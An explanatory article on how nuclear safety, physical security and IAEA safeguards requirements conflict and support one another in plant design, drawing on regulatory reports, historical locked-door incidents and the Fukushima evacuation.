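# Design conflicts and synergies among nuclear safety, security and safeguards requirements

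## What safety, security and safeguards require, and why they collide

Nuclear reactors, fuel stores and fuel factories are subject to safety, security and safeguards requirements, together known as 3S. Safety measures prevent accidents and limit their consequences for workers, the public and the environment. Security measures prevent, detect and respond to theft, sabotage and other deliberate acts by individuals or groups. Under safeguards, international inspectors, mainly from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), verify that a state does not divert nuclear material or misuse its facilities to make weapons.

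Each discipline has its own experts and rules, but all three have to work with the same building. A thick-walled reactor building keeps radioactive material in after an accident and keeps attackers out. A locked door in front of an emergency pump stops a saboteur, but it also delays an operator who needs to reach the pump quickly. *Safety, Security and Safeguards from a Regulatory Perspective* (2023) includes both kinds of case. It was written by the SMR Regulators' Forum, a group of national regulators who exchange information on small modular reactors (SMRs), which are factory-built units of up to about 300 megawatts. It uses "interface" for any decision point in a design at which two or three of the disciplines have requirements.

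### What each discipline guards against

Safety engineers protect against accidents, which start with unintended events such as a pump failing, an operator misreading a gauge or a flood reaching the generators. They usually rely on independent layers of protection, spare equipment and, in many newer designs, passive safety. Passive safety functions work through physical effects such as the natural circulation of water and need no power or operator action. To judge whether these measures are good enough, analysts build a probabilistic safety assessment, a model that uses event trees and fault trees to estimate how often failures would combine into an accident.

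Security planners must protect a plant against people who want to obtain material for a bomb or cause a radioactive release, including insiders with authorized access. The IAEA's *Webinar on Safety, Security and Safeguards Interfaces and Challenges* (2022) divides physical protection into deterrence, detection, delay and response. Sensors detect intruders, and barriers slow them down so that an armed force can arrive before they finish. The state sets a design basis threat, which describes the attacker capabilities against which the operator must protect the facility. Planners also identify vital areas, the protected spaces containing equipment or material whose sabotage could lead to high radiological consequences.

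In safeguards the suspect is the state itself, often acting through the plant's operator, so the people inspectors check include those who hold the keys and keep the books. Inspectors start from nuclear material accounting, which means measuring and recording how much material is where, so that a loss will show up. Measuring everything again at each visit would take far too long, so they also put seals on containers and cameras in fuel halls. An unbroken record from seals, cameras and sensors gives them continuity of knowledge, so they do not have to measure an item again.

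In 2025, the IAEA conducted nearly 3,000 verifications in the field across 191 states, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) describes a rising workload and a constrained budget, which is one reason to make plants easy to inspect. Inspectors cannot offer certainty, so they aim for credible assurance and a risk of early detection high enough to deter a government from violations.

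### Who sets the rules and who checks them

The IAEA's *Regulatory Oversight of the Interfaces between Nuclear Safety and Nuclear Security* (2024) places responsibility for safety and security entirely with the state. A national regulator typically licenses and inspects the plant, and the operating organization has prime responsibility for running it safely. The IAEA publishes safety standards and security guidance, which governments can adopt.

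Security works similarly but with more secrecy. Kovacic, Parada and colleagues point out in *The Meaning of Risk for Safety, Security, and Safeguards* that each state has its own design basis threat, usually classified, which makes it hard to agree on common international methods.

The IAEA itself checks compliance with safeguards. A non-nuclear-weapon state party to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons concludes a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the agency, covering all nuclear material in all its peaceful activities. The state must run a national system of accounting and control, the operator keeps the accounts on site, and IAEA inspectors verify the declarations. Regional bodies, such as the European Atomic Energy Community, also apply safeguards. The inspectorate, rather than the designer or operator, develops the safeguards approach for each plant, so a designer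 can satisfy a national safety regulator without learning what the inspectors will need.

### Why security and safeguards came late

The nuclear industry worried about radioactive releases from its earliest days, and safety analysis developed as part of the design process, while security and safeguards did not. The SMR Regulators' Forum attributes this partly to timing, since the final security arrangements are among the last things installed during construction and safeguards start to matter only when fuel arrives. It also notes that safeguards measures were highly standardized and that an outside body was responsible for them. The IAEA's *Security during the Lifetime of a Nuclear Facility* adds that designers often gave security too little thought until late in the design, or until they had settled the operational and safety features.

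Designers also have little incentive to consider safeguards early. They tend to believe that the IAEA will work out safeguards with states and operators, so they see little to gain from following the subject. They also answer to shareholders, who ask where the financial benefit is. A comprehensive safeguards agreement requires a state to submit preliminary design information only once it has decided to build the plant or to authorize its construction, and any earlier discussions are voluntary.

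The disciplines then advanced one at a time, in response to events. *A Systems View of Nuclear Security and Nuclear Safety*, by two IAEA advisory groups, describes safety and security as largely independent efforts in the past. The attacks of 11 September 2001 drew attention to security, and the Fukushima Daiichi accident of 2011 led to a broad re-examination of safety. Much of the resulting work had to be done on existing plants, and the Forum attributes inefficiencies, cost overruns and extra burden on operating staff to retrofitting without regard to the whole.

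Addressing safeguards late in design has caused only modest problems so far, because most power reactors are water-cooled and the IAEA knows them well. Kovacic and colleagues doubt that this will last. For a reactor with liquid fuel or an unfamiliar fuel cycle, suitable inspection equipment may not exist when the design is finished, and the owner then faces delays and rebuilding. Interest in "safeguards by design" is therefore growing. In July 2026, the IAEA safeguards evaluator Kristine Madden argued in World Nuclear News' *Viewpoint* for building safeguards into a plant's systems instead of adding them around those systems afterwards.

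### Words with more than one meaning

The word "safeguards" has several meanings, which confuse specialists as well as newcomers. Here it always means international verification. In the United States it can also mean domestic protection of nuclear material against thieves and saboteurs, and older plant documents use "engineered safeguards" for safety systems such as emergency cooling. Kovacic and colleagues specify in a footnote which sense they intend.

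"Containment" is more confusing, since both meanings can apply in one building. Reactor containment is the strong, leak-tight structure that keeps radioactive material from escaping in an accident. In the safeguards phrase "containment and surveillance", it means the seals and barriers that, together with cameras, show that nobody has moved material. These can include a paper seal on a cabinet.

The field uses "synergy" for a measure that serves two disciplines at once. The Forum acknowledges in a footnote that the term is wrong, because the combined effect of such a measure is no greater than the sum of its parts, but keeps it since it is in common use.

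### Opponents who adapt

One cause of conflict is that the disciplines assume different sources of trouble. Safety measures deal with unintended events, such as a pipe break, that are not timed to exploit weaknesses. Security and safeguards measures deal with opponents who may study the defences and change their plans accordingly.

The three disciplines also calculate risk differently. According to Kovacic and colleagues, safety analysts usually define risk as a set of triplets (Sᵢ, pᵢ, Xᵢ), where Sᵢ is a scenario, pᵢ its probability and Xᵢ a measure of its consequences. Long operating experience helps them estimate the probabilities. Security analysts have no comparable record, because attacks are rare and the intentions behind them vary. They therefore assume that an attack takes place, and estimate how likely it is to succeed and how much harm it would do. Analysts of weapons proliferation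 likewise assume that the state makes the attempt. Kovacic and colleagues suspect that the disciplines may never share one definition of risk.

Safety and security requirements are hard to weigh against each other when they conflict. A safety engineer may be able to estimate how much an extra exit would reduce the expected harm from fires, but a security planner can say only that the exit would help an attacker if one came. The two effects can't be measured on a common scale, so choosing between them requires judgement.

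Adaptive opponents also change what counts as a good design. Two pumps protect against random failure, but one explosive charge can wreck both if they stand side by side. Safety engineers already separate spare equipment to protect it from fire and flood, so safety and security can often agree on layout. The Forum suggests placing redundant safety equipment in different vital areas. Working practices are harder to reconcile. The IAEA webinar lists transparency, rapid evacuation and the "safety first" principle among the safety practices that may challenge security.

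In safeguards, the adaptive opponent may be the organization that supplies the data. An operator wants to know whether an instrument is accurate, but an inspector also has to ask whether someone has fed it a false signal. This concern applies to joint-use equipment, whose data serve both the operator and the inspectorate. It is why inspectorates use authentication measures, which let them confirm that data come from the stated sensor and that nobody has altered them.

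### Two kinds of access

Sanders, Pope and colleagues (2015), in *Interfaces among Safety, Security, and Safeguards (3S)*, instead trace conflicts and synergies to two kinds of access that people need. They went through the IAEA's model agreements article by article to see where each arises.

Safety, security and safeguards requirements conflict over access to nuclear material. Safety rules keep people away from it because of the radiation, and security rules keep them away to prevent theft and sabotage. Safeguards inspectors, however, have to reach it, or at least measure it by independent means. Their measurements, seals, cameras and remote radiation monitors also produce information that safety and security staff could use.

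Safety, security and safeguards staff all need to know what material is in the plant, where it is and what condition it is in. Sharing records saves each group from collecting the same information. But security staff must restrict some of it, especially the details of physical protection, because an attacker could use it.

The design basis threat is an early example of this problem. According to the Forum, the state should give the threat assessment or design basis threat to the reactor's developer, under suitable protection, so that the developer can design against it. According to the IAEA webinar, which is much stricter, the document is classified, states cannot routinely share it with vendors for this purpose, and any exception should follow the need-to-know rule after security vetting. A designer may therefore have to protect a plant against an attacker whose description is secret. Using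 a generic description of the threat, which the Forum mentions, is one partial remedy because it lets more people take part in the analysis.

The two-access scheme is compact and explains a lot, but not everything. The locked pump room concerns equipment, not nuclear material, and the lock obstructs the plant's own operator. Another case in the Forum's report does not involve access at all. In it, an earthquake topples a cabinet of IAEA equipment onto a component that the plant needs for safety. Sanders and colleagues also call their ratings of individual articles subjective and dependent on the facility. The scheme works best as a prompt for questions, alongside the one about opponents.

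### The rule that measures must not compromise one another

The main international rule on the subject is a single sentence, Requirement 8 of the IAEA's *SSR-2/1 (Rev. 1) Safety of Nuclear Power Plants*, the agency's standard for power plant design. It requires designers to integrate safety measures, security measures and the arrangements for the state's system of accounting for and controlling nuclear material "so that they do not compromise one another".

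Requirement 8 forbids the measures from harming one another but does not require them to help one another. It covers the state's accounting system but does not mention inspectors' access or their cameras. Unlike the neighbouring requirements, it has no paragraphs of detail. The standard also places security and material accounting outside its scope. Elsewhere it says that organizations whose work affects the safety of the design must give safety matters the highest priority, but this is not a method for deciding how much security or inspectability to give up in a particular case. The agency's security recommendations go a little further for new facilities, where physical protection, safety and material accounting should "support each other" and designers should consider physical protection as early as possible.

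The IAEA's *Document Preparation Profile (DPP)* (2025) sets out a full revision of the standard that would consider security by design and safeguards by design from the early stages, possibly with an appendix on the interfaces. Drafting is scheduled to start in the third quarter of 2026 and member states are due to comment in early 2029, so designers of the current wave of small reactors will do much of their work under the existing one-sentence version.

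### One room, three visitors

In the hall where a power plant keeps its used fuel under water, the safety engineer is concerned with cooling. Fuel just removed from the reactor gives off a lot of heat, so the water must stay in place and keep circulating, and staff must be able to reach the pumps and leave the hall quickly.

The security planner sees the same pumps as sabotage targets. Kovacic and colleagues reason that intense radiation makes the fuel hard to steal, so an attacker is more likely to try to cause a radioactive release, perhaps with an insider's help. The planner would like fewer doors and a lock on the pump room. The lock conflicts directly with the safety engineer's wish for quick access, but it does not matter to the inspector as long as it does not block access to the fuel.

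The safeguards inspector looks down through the water and counts the fuel assemblies to check that every one in the operator's records is in the pool and that none has left since the last visit. A camera on the wall helps, and it doesn't affect safety provided that its mounting cannot fall on anything important. The security planner may object if the pictures leave the site, because they could show a stranger the hall's layout and when people come and go. Stacking smaller fuel elements to save floor space would trouble the inspector more, since the upper ones would hide the lower ones from view.

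Some measures support safety, security and safeguards together. An unexpected change on a radiation monitor can warn the safety engineer of a fault, the security planner of tampering and the inspector of a movement of fuel. Once the fuel has cooled enough, the operator can transfer it to dry casks, heavy containers that need no pumps and leave less material within an intruder's reach. Because the inspector cannot see the fuel once the cask is closed, he or she verifies it beforehand and then seals the cask. The seal does not affect cooling, and a broken seal is also useful information for the guards.

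## Emergency exits and emergency entry versus access control

The lock on the pump room is one example of a wider conflict over doors. In an emergency, workers have to leave a plant quickly, while operators, firefighters and medics have to get in, sometimes through the same doors at the same time. Security planners want few openings, all of them locked. *Nuclear Safety and Nuclear Security Interface Workshop* (Natha, 2022), a set of slides from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, lists this as one of two main points where safety and security may conflict, the other being openness versus secrecy.

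The SMR Regulators' Forum points out that barriers and access controls affect both the length of exit paths and the number of emergency exits. If a planner removes the exit at the end of a corridor to avoid guarding another door, a worker there may have to walk 60 metres farther. That takes a minute at one metre per second, and longer in smoke, and everyone on that floor has to share the remaining door. Putting the exit back shortens the walk but gives an intruder another way in. Smaller plants also involve a trade-off. The Forum expects a compact layout to help the guards respond, but an intruder may also meet fewer barriers on the way to a vital area.

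### Operators behind locked doors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has records of locks hindering operators since the 1970s. In the first case in the NRC's *Assurance of Safety and Safeguards During an Emergency* (1977), a plant lost its outside power supply, the reactor shut down automatically, and all the electrically locked doors to vital areas failed. According to the drawings, the locks had an uninterruptible supply, but nobody had connected their control console to it. Operators had to wait for a guard with the only key at hand. Other keys on site were either locked away or with someone who did not know what they opened.

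Three workers at the same plant were trapped because the electric lock on one door had failed, the second door needed a grand-master key they didn't have, and hot water was running down the only open stairwell. They telephoned for help, and a guard let them out from the other side of the failed door. At a second plant, inspectors found two emergency exits chained and padlocked from the inside. At a third, a technician accidentally shut down the reactor and cut the station's power, which disabled some locks and delayed the staff coming to help.

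Locks installed for safety rather than security can also obstruct other safety measures. *Locked out at Limerick* (Lochbaum, 2011) describes a test in September 1985 at a plant near Philadelphia, where operators practised shutting down the reactor from outside the control room. A valve in a cooling system failed to open, and the operator who went to open it by hand found the room locked because it was a high-radiation area.

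At the Surry plant in Virginia, water and steam from a burst pipe soaked a card reader about 15 metres away, and key cards stopped opening the plant's doors. According to the NRC's *Impact of Locked Doors and Barriers on Plant and Personnel Safety*, staff opened the control room doors and posted guards there, while one operator was stuck in a stairway for a time. The plant later installed electric override switches.

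The most closely documented case of operators hurrying through locked doors in an emergency took place at Davis-Besse in Ohio, early on 9 June 1985. The NRC's *Loss of Main and Auxiliary Feedwater Event at the Davis-Besse Plant* (1985) is the report of a team that began interviewing the operators three days later. The plant had lost all the water feeding its two steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor and in this type of plant can boil dry in as little as five minutes. By 1:44 a.m. the operators had tried everything they could from the control room, and the pumps and valves they needed were in locked compartments deep in the plant.

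Two operators ran down three levels to the pump room, against the company's no-running rule. The only entrance was a padlocked sliding hatch, and one operator threw the keys ahead to the other to save time. Two more operators went to open a pair of chained and locked valves. One of the operators had no valve key or door keys, only a plastic card for readers that had been known to fail. They got through, and both valves were open before 1:50. Meanwhile, the assistant shift supervisor brought a backup pump into service in about four minutes, which had taken colleagues 15 to 20 minutes in walk-throughs.

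The emergency pumps took longer to recover, and the steam generators had essentially boiled dry before any water arrived. The NRC team attributed the delay to too little hands-on training in resetting the pumps. Davis-Besse is therefore poor evidence that locked doors cause accidents, but it is better evidence that much depended, for a few minutes, on the right people having the right keys.

When staff forwarded the NRC's engineering evaluation *Delayed Access to Safety-Related Areas During Plant Operation*, they suggested telling plants about procedures for controlling keys during an emergency shutdown. In July 1986 the NRC issued Information Notice 86-55 on delayed access to safety-related areas and equipment during plant emergencies.

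### What a door should do

An electric lock that loses power either unlocks ("fails open") or stays locked ("fails secure"). In 1977 the NRC judged that a lock on a vital area that failed open did not provide the required protection. It told plants to use three measures together. The whole locking system, including its controls, needed an uninterruptible supply. Each lock needed a mechanical override, such as a key held by people who knew when and how to use it. Staff also had to test the locks, the overrides and the switch to backup power regularly. The first plant in the bulletin was supposed to have an uninterruptible supply, but the connection was missing, which a test would have revealed.

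Six years later the NRC was more flexible, telling plants in *Impact of Security Practices on Safe Operations* (1983) that interior doors to vital areas could fail open, provided that procedures called for prompt compensation such as guards at strategic points. This solves the operator's problem but requires labour, because a power cut may open a dozen doors at once and guards have to cover them for as long as it lasts. The NRC later reported that some plants had given little or no thought to prolonged security failures.

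*Interfaces between Nuclear Safety and Nuclear Security* (2019), from the Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association (WENRA), recommends a similar compromise, in which security equipment should fail secure where this does not affect nuclear safety. It gives a mechanical backup for an electric door control as an example.

Designers can avoid much of the conflict by treating the two sides of a door separately. A mechanical handle on the inside lets anyone out, with or without power, while the outside stays locked. US rules follow this pattern, requiring emergency exits from protected and vital areas to have alarms or intrusion sensors and locks that allow rapid exit. The fire code NFPA 101, which the NRC cites, forbids any lock on an emergency exit that would prevent escape from inside. Entry remains a problem because an operator outside still needs a working card, a key or somebody to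 open the door.

If a fire alarm releases every lock in both directions, responders can move freely, but so can anyone who sets off the alarm. Natha asks which emergency doors a fire alarm should activate and how alarm station staff should rank fire alarms against security alarms. A more cautious design releases the doors only for exit and leaves entry controlled by cards, keys and guards. This works only if the fire crew knows which locked doors are on its route. Fire-fighting procedures for older US plants must identify every locked door on the access and escape routes and how to get through it.

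During an attack, guards want the doors locked. Locking them only against entry still lets people escape a fire, though perhaps into the attackers' path. Locking them against exit as well may protect staff from gunfire, but it can trap them in smoke. Judging which danger is greater is hard to automate, so someone needs the authority to override an automatic lockdown.

US rules allow a plant to suspend security measures in an emergency if at least a licensed senior operator approves. They also require plants to give authorized emergency personnel prompt access to the affected areas. According to the NRC, almost all US plants had fitted mechanical key overrides to their electronically controlled doors by 1995. However, an insider can copy or lend these keys.

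Extra layers of electronic control may do more harm than good. "Anti-passback" systems prevent two people from sharing a card by refusing entry to any card already recorded as inside. In 1983 the NRC advised against these systems, and against requiring each person to type in a code, because a mistake or malfunction could shut out an operator. After an evacuation through open gates, an anti-passback system would also still list the evacuees as inside.

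### How often a locked door would matter

In 1995, NRC staff estimated the probability that a card-reader system would fail and keep an operator from reaching equipment in time. One of 138 fire-suppression discharges had disabled the electronic access system, so they used 0.01 for that failure. They assumed another 0.01 for the lack of a working key or other override. For the fastest accident sequence, they estimated a 0.12 probability that the operator could not break through three doors before core damage began, given up to five minutes to fetch tools and up to six minutes per door. The product of the three probabilities is about 1 in 80,000.

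Staff also entered a larger figure, 1 in 10,000, into two existing plant risk models, and the frequency of core melt barely changed. For the pressurized-water reactor, it rose from 1.408 to 1.411 per 100,000 reactor-years. Improvements would have cost about $1.1 million per plant. The NRC gave the issue low priority and dropped it after a review in 2010.

The multiplication treats the three failures as independent, but the 1977 cases give reason to doubt that. At two of those plants, the loss of power that accompanied the shutdown also disabled the locks, and at one of them the keys were not where people needed them. If the locks always fail in such an accident and the key is missing one time in ten, the product becomes 1 × 0.1 × 0.12, or 0.012, which is a thousand times higher. The NRC's calculations include a similar increase, 0.01, in the operator's chance of failure. This adds about 0.35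 core melts per 100,000 reactor-years for the pressurized-water reactor and 0.67 for the boiling-water reactor. Both are below the one per 100,000 that the agency generally needed to justify ordering changes, so its conclusion on core damage holds up fairly well.

However, the estimate excludes injuries to workers from hazards other than radiation, which the NRC said were beyond its authority, so the three people who were stuck in 1977 would not have counted. It also excludes an attacker who deliberately disables the card readers. The estimate is reassuring partly because the doors are weak. An operator or an intruder with a crowbar can get through a typical plant door in less than six minutes, sometimes with no delay.

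### A new exit that defeats the guards

Security planners judge a door by how long it would delay an attacker. *Safety, Security, and Safeguards (3S) Interface Identification and Characterisation in Generation IV*, by Renda, Cojazzi and colleagues, describes the usual procedure for a new reactor design. The team defines what the protection has to achieve, places sensors, barriers and guards, and uses path analysis to examine the routes an attacker might take. If a route is too quick, the team changes the design and runs the analysis again.

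Guards can stop an intruder only if, after a sensor detects him, the remaining barriers delay him for longer than the guards take to arrive. Barriers he crossed before detection don't help, because the guards had not yet started to respond.

In a hypothetical plant, guards need 200 seconds to arrive after an intruder is detected, and barriers delay the intruder for 240 seconds, so the guards arrive with 40 seconds to spare. A safety review then finds that people in an inner room are too far from an exit, and the designers add an emergency door. An intruder who forces this door bypasses 90 seconds of barriers. The remaining barriers delay him for only 150 seconds, so he reaches the target 50 seconds before the guards.

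| Arrangement | Delay after detection | Guards arrive after | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original layout | 240 s | 200 s | +40 s |
| New exit, nothing else changed | 150 s | 200 s | −50 s |
| New exit that takes 90 s to force from outside | 240 s | 200 s | +40 s |
| New exit, with a sensor before an outer fence that takes 60 s to cross | 210 s | 200 s | +10 s |
| Original layout, with a fire alarm that unlocks doors worth 120 s | 120 s | 200 s | −80 s |

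Strengthening the original entrance would not help, because an attacker can choose the quickest route. A new opening either leaves the weakest route as it was or makes it weaker. The designers have to add at least 50 seconds of delay to the new route, detect the intruder at least 50 seconds earlier or bring the guards closer. They should also allow some margin, since these times are estimates and a guard may be slow to start. Detecting people earlier usually means more false alarms from animals and weather.

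A heavy door with no handle on the outside can restore the full 90 seconds of delay without slowing anyone who is leaving, but only against outsiders. If an insider pushes it open for an accomplice, the door adds no delay and the total falls back to 150 seconds.

The last row of the table covers the original layout, without the added exit. If a fire alarm unlocks inner doors that would otherwise delay an attacker by 120 seconds, the defence fails for as long as the alarm lasts, and an attacker may set it off. Guards can compensate by moving to the vital areas whenever a fire alarm sounds, but this takes them away from their other posts.

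### Leaving under cover of an alarm

An insider can also use an evacuation to smuggle something out. Hundreds of people leave at once through doors that normally stay closed, and nobody wants to stop them for a search. Natha asks whether a reported fire might be a diversion, whether cameras and sensors keep recording, and how staff account for material and documents.

During an evacuation, plants usually move security checks from the exits to the assembly point. Staff count people there, match them to the entry records, and scan or search them before letting them go. They also check the nuclear material inside the plant before normal work resumes. These checks matter more for the small, portable amounts that a worker may handle in a fuel factory or laboratory than for used reactor fuel, which is hard to steal.

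TEPCO's *List of Documents concerning the Response Status at Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power* (2012), the operator's record based on logs and interviews, describes how staff waived exit contamination checks during the plant's evacuation on 11 March 2011. About 6,400 people were at the site when the earthquake struck, some 2,400 of them in radiation-controlled areas. Crowds built up at the exit monitors, where workers' bodies are normally surveyed for contamination. Radiation control officers were told by telephone to let everyone out without a survey, under a procedure written after an earlier earthquake. They opened the monitor gate and a side door.

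A second crowd formed at the security gates of the protected area, and guards feared that people would knock each other over. They reported this to the manager for physical protection, who told them to "prioritize saving lives and open the exit gate". The guards opened the building gates and the surrounding vehicle gates, and left them open in case anyone was still inside. The first tsunami wave arrived 41 minutes after the earthquake.

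At 15:50 the safety team began surveying evacuees for contamination in the car park that served as the assembly point. Some workers had gone straight to the main and west gates, where surveying did not begin until about 17:00. Surveys continued until around midnight. A search for stolen material would have had the same gap, so checks at an assembly point need an outer boundary that prevents people from leaving unchecked.

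Getting back in was harder because the tsunami had washed away the gate that vehicles normally used to reach Units 1 to 4, and driftwood blocked the one nearest the emergency centre. At about 19:00 a team used tools to open a third gate, between Units 2 and 3. Workers then drove batteries through it to the control room of Units 1 and 2, where they restored the reactor water level readings at 21:19 and 21:50. Vehicle access also mattered for cooling. According to the *Special Report on the Nuclear Accident at the Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power* (2011) by INPO, a US industry body, the reactors at Units 2 and 3 went without cooling water after their steam-driven pumps stopped, until fire engines restored the supply. Better locks would have made little difference because water and debris were the main obstacles at the gates, but a spare vehicle entrance on higher ground might have helped.

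An account published by Brookings (2017) describes how staff checking whether a service building had electricity became trapped in its entrance area and nearly drowned. They could not reach site security by telephone, and the water was up to their chins when an older colleague broke the glass from outside. A release that depends on a guard answering the telephone is of little use in a disaster that ties up the lines.

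### What safer exits cost

The cheapest improvement is an exit that opens only outward and has no handle outside. An insider can still open it, so it needs a sensor that sets off an alarm. Guards have to check every alarm, including those caused by staff taking a short cut. If they stop checking promptly, the alarm provides little protection.

A delayed exit sounds an alarm as soon as someone pushes the bar but opens only after, say, 15 seconds, which gives a guard time to look at the camera. If there is a fire that the detectors have not picked up, the delay also keeps people inside for those 15 seconds, and a crowd pressing against a closed door can be dangerous. A fire alarm should cancel the delay, but a thief can then avoid the wait by triggering the fire alarm first.

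Mantraps are small spaces between two doors, only one of which opens at a time in normal use. Renda and colleagues suggest that they can slow attackers while still letting people out in an emergency. To allow this, the doors must open freely in the exit direction, even when both have lost power. In everyday use, people have to queue because only a few can pass through at a time. Stretchers, hoses and replacement parts may not fit, so the plant needs another entrance for them, which also has to be defended.

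Safe havens, unlike emergency exits, keep people inside. Renda and colleagues mention earlier designs of theirs that delayed people leaving the facility during an attack. Staff wait in a protected room instead of running through the building, and an insider among them can't slip away. The room takes up space and needs fire-resistant walls, clean air and a way to communicate. Somebody also has to recognize an attack correctly, because people who shelter from a supposed gunman may be sitting above a real fire.

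Restricting who may enter vital areas helps both safety and security, because fewer people have to evacuate in an emergency and fewer have the chance to tamper with equipment. The NRC reported cases of unauthorized breaker operation and misaligned valves at sites where large numbers of staff could enter vital areas without an escort. But if managers restrict access too much, the nearest person who could help in an emergency may not be able to get in. Operators, fire crews and medics need access rights that fit their emergency duties, even if they rarely enter these areas.

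### Who is in command

A fire may be an accident, sabotage or a diversion, and the first people to respond often can't tell which. WENRA recommends treating an event as "cause agnostic" until someone has confirmed what started it. In practice, guards secure the area and preserve evidence while operators cool the reactor, and neither group waits for the other to explain the event.

Plants have an emergency plan for accidents and a contingency plan for attacks, and the two can conflict. One may require staff to gather in an open car park, while the other requires treating anyone outdoors as a possible attacker. In 1983 the NRC warned that plans written and reviewed separately could contain inconsistencies that affect safe operation, and recommended that management review them together. It also suggested cross-training and adding someone with operating experience to the team that audits security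 each year.

Emergency services coming from off site raise the same problem at the gate. An ambulance has to get in within minutes, but an attacker could arrive in one. Natha suggests thinking in advance about calls ahead of arrival and an escort vehicle for the crew to follow. If a guard and a vehicle are available, an escort lets guards watch the ambulance without delaying it for a long search.

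Someone still has to decide when safety and security needs conflict. At Fukushima the physical protection manager ordered the gates open, and in the United States a senior operator approves the suspension of security measures. Both arrangements suit an accident, but during an attack the operator knows how long the reactor can wait and the guard commander knows which corridors are safe, so neither can decide well alone. WENRA asks for clear command arrangements and joint exercises but leaves plants and governments to choose the commander. A workable split would have the operator set the deadline for reaching a piece of equipment and the guard commander choose the route. They would need to practice this, and the SMR Regulators' Forum expects coordination to be especially hard for small reactors that may be run remotely.

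The time available depends largely on the reactor. Renda and colleagues note that advanced designs typically take longer to reach core damage after losing cooling, so in some scenarios there may be time for off-site forces to arrive and for operators to act afterwards. At a plant like Davis-Besse, where the steam generators can boil dry in five minutes, operators may have to set out before the guards have secured the route.

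## Sealed and inaccessible equipment versus inspector access

A welded lid cannot be opened from either side without cutting metal, whereas a door can suit both operators and guards if its two sides are designed differently. Safety engineers and security planners often want equipment sealed this way. A closed vessel contains radioactive material, thick shielding protects staff, and fewer entrances give an intruder fewer routes in. Underground rooms withstand an aircraft crash better than surface buildings, although the SMR Regulators' Forum warns that they may flood.

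Inspectors have to confirm that the material inside is still there and matches what the operator declared. They can look at it, count it or measure its radiation. If they can't do any of these, they have to rely on a seal that a colleague attached after the last measurement.

### A core sealed for its whole life

A large power reactor usually shuts down for refuelling every year or two. The operators remove the vessel head, flood the space above the core and move fuel under water, where inspectors can see it. Some very small reactors would never be opened for refuelling on site. The Generation IV International Forum's *Proliferation Resistance and Physical Protection Crosscutting Topics* (2022) describes designs in which a factory loads the fuel, closes the vessel and ships the whole unit, which goes back after 15 to 30 years.

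Staff have fewer chances to drop or damage fuel when a reactor is not refuelled on site. A government that wanted the fuel would have to cut open the vessel or remove the whole reactor, and either would be hard to hide from anyone watching the site. The Generation IV International Forum therefore counts the lack of access as an inherent barrier to proliferation.

The SMR Regulators' Forum lists the same feature as a problem because it makes misuse of the plant and diversion of its fuel harder to detect. Inspectors have no regular outage during which they can count the fuel. If someone tampered with the vessel before the cameras were running, any loss of fuel might go unnoticed until the unit returned to the factory. If the core has excess reactivity, someone may also be able to place extra uranium nearby to make plutonium without changing the readings that inspectors monitor. Small reactors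 give off little heat, so satellites are less useful for checking whether they are running.

A core that has to last for decades also gives thieves more to steal, because it starts with roughly twice as much fissile material as a periodically refuelled core with the same lifetime output. At the end of its life, it still contains about as much as the refuelled core had at the start. Its radiation is also weaker, because it runs at low power density. The Generation IV International Forum roughly estimates the dose rate at one metre to be 1 sievert per hour per kilogram of heavy metal loaded. That is dangerous, but a thief might finish handling the fuel before the radiation disabled him. A microreactor that fits in a shipping container could also be stolen whole.

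A sealed core thus makes fuel harder to remove, but inspectors may take longer to notice if any is taken. Since deterrence depends on early detection, the design is an improvement only if inspectors can trust the equipment that monitors the vessel. They would also need to verify the fuel at the factory before the vessel is sealed, and treat the reactor from then on as a single sealed item. This is awkward if the factory and the plant are in countries with different safeguards agreements. In a nuclear-weapon state, for example, the IAEA can inspect only facilities that the government has offered.

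### Coolants that hide the fuel

Water shields people from spent fuel and lets them see it. The fuel also gives off a faint blue glow in water, called Cerenkov light, which inspectors look for with special viewers. Molten sodium, lead and lead-bismuth are opaque, so inspectors cannot see fuel through them. Reactor designers like these coolants partly for safety, because they boil far above the operating temperature, which lets the plant run without high pressure. Sodium also reacts with air, so the vessel has to stay closed.

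The ELFR, a lead-cooled reactor design, has fuel assemblies long enough for their upper ends to stick out of the lead, where cameras can watch them continuously. Inspectors can see whether an assembly has been removed, but they can tell little about the rods below from the visible end, so they would still have to measure the assembly before it went in.

Inspectors can lack direct access to fuel even when the coolant is transparent. In helium-cooled reactors with graphite fuel blocks, nothing blocks the view, but there is no water to shield an inspector standing above the core. Inspectors therefore have to rely on cameras to read the blocks' serial numbers and on radiation detectors to take measurements. Other helium-cooled reactors use fuel pebbles about 6 centimetres across, which circulate several times through closed pipes. Instruments count the pebbles and measure how much of their fuel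 has been used, but the pebbles cannot be identified individually, so inspectors also need to know that nobody has altered the pipework. Reactors with fuel dissolved in molten salt have no separate fuel items to count, so inspectors have to take samples, and the salt may corrode their instruments.

Inaccessible fuel also has safeguards advantages. The Generation IV International Forum points out that fuel is awkward to divert if someone has to handle it without letting air in and then clean off the coolant.

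### Stacked fuel and closed casks

Owners of small reactors may stack short fuel assemblies to save space. Suppose a pool holds 400 of them, two deep. An inspector looking down can count only the top 200. The operator has to lift those for the inspector to see the rest, which takes more than 33 hours at ten minutes each, and every lift risks dropping an assembly. A designer could avoid this with racks that leave a side view for a camera, or with a lockable cover over the lower layer, which inspectors could seal after measuring the assemblies beneath. Either is much easier to arrange before the racks are installed in the pool.

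Dry casks pose the same difficulty on a larger scale. Nuclear Engineering International's *home and dry* cites an IAEA estimate that power plants had discharged more than 400,000 tonnes of spent fuel by the end of 2024, of which 106,000 tonnes were in dry storage. Welding a cask shut helps safety because there is no lid gasket to wear out, and helps security because the cask is slow to break into. But most countries are decades away from a permanent repository, and some casks may have to serve beyond their original design life. Throughout that time, inspectors may have to rely on what earlier inspectors saw when the casks were loaded.

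They do this through continuity of knowledge, which for a cask takes four steps:

1. **Measure.** Before the cask is closed, inspectors identify and count the assemblies, measure their radiation and compare the results with the operator's records.
2. **Seal.** They watch the lid go on and attach seals so that nobody can remove it without leaving a trace.
3. **Watch.** Cameras and radiation monitors cover the interval before sealing and any later movement of the cask.
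4. **Check.** On each visit, inspectors examine the seal's identity and condition, and compare the camera images with the movements that the operator declared.

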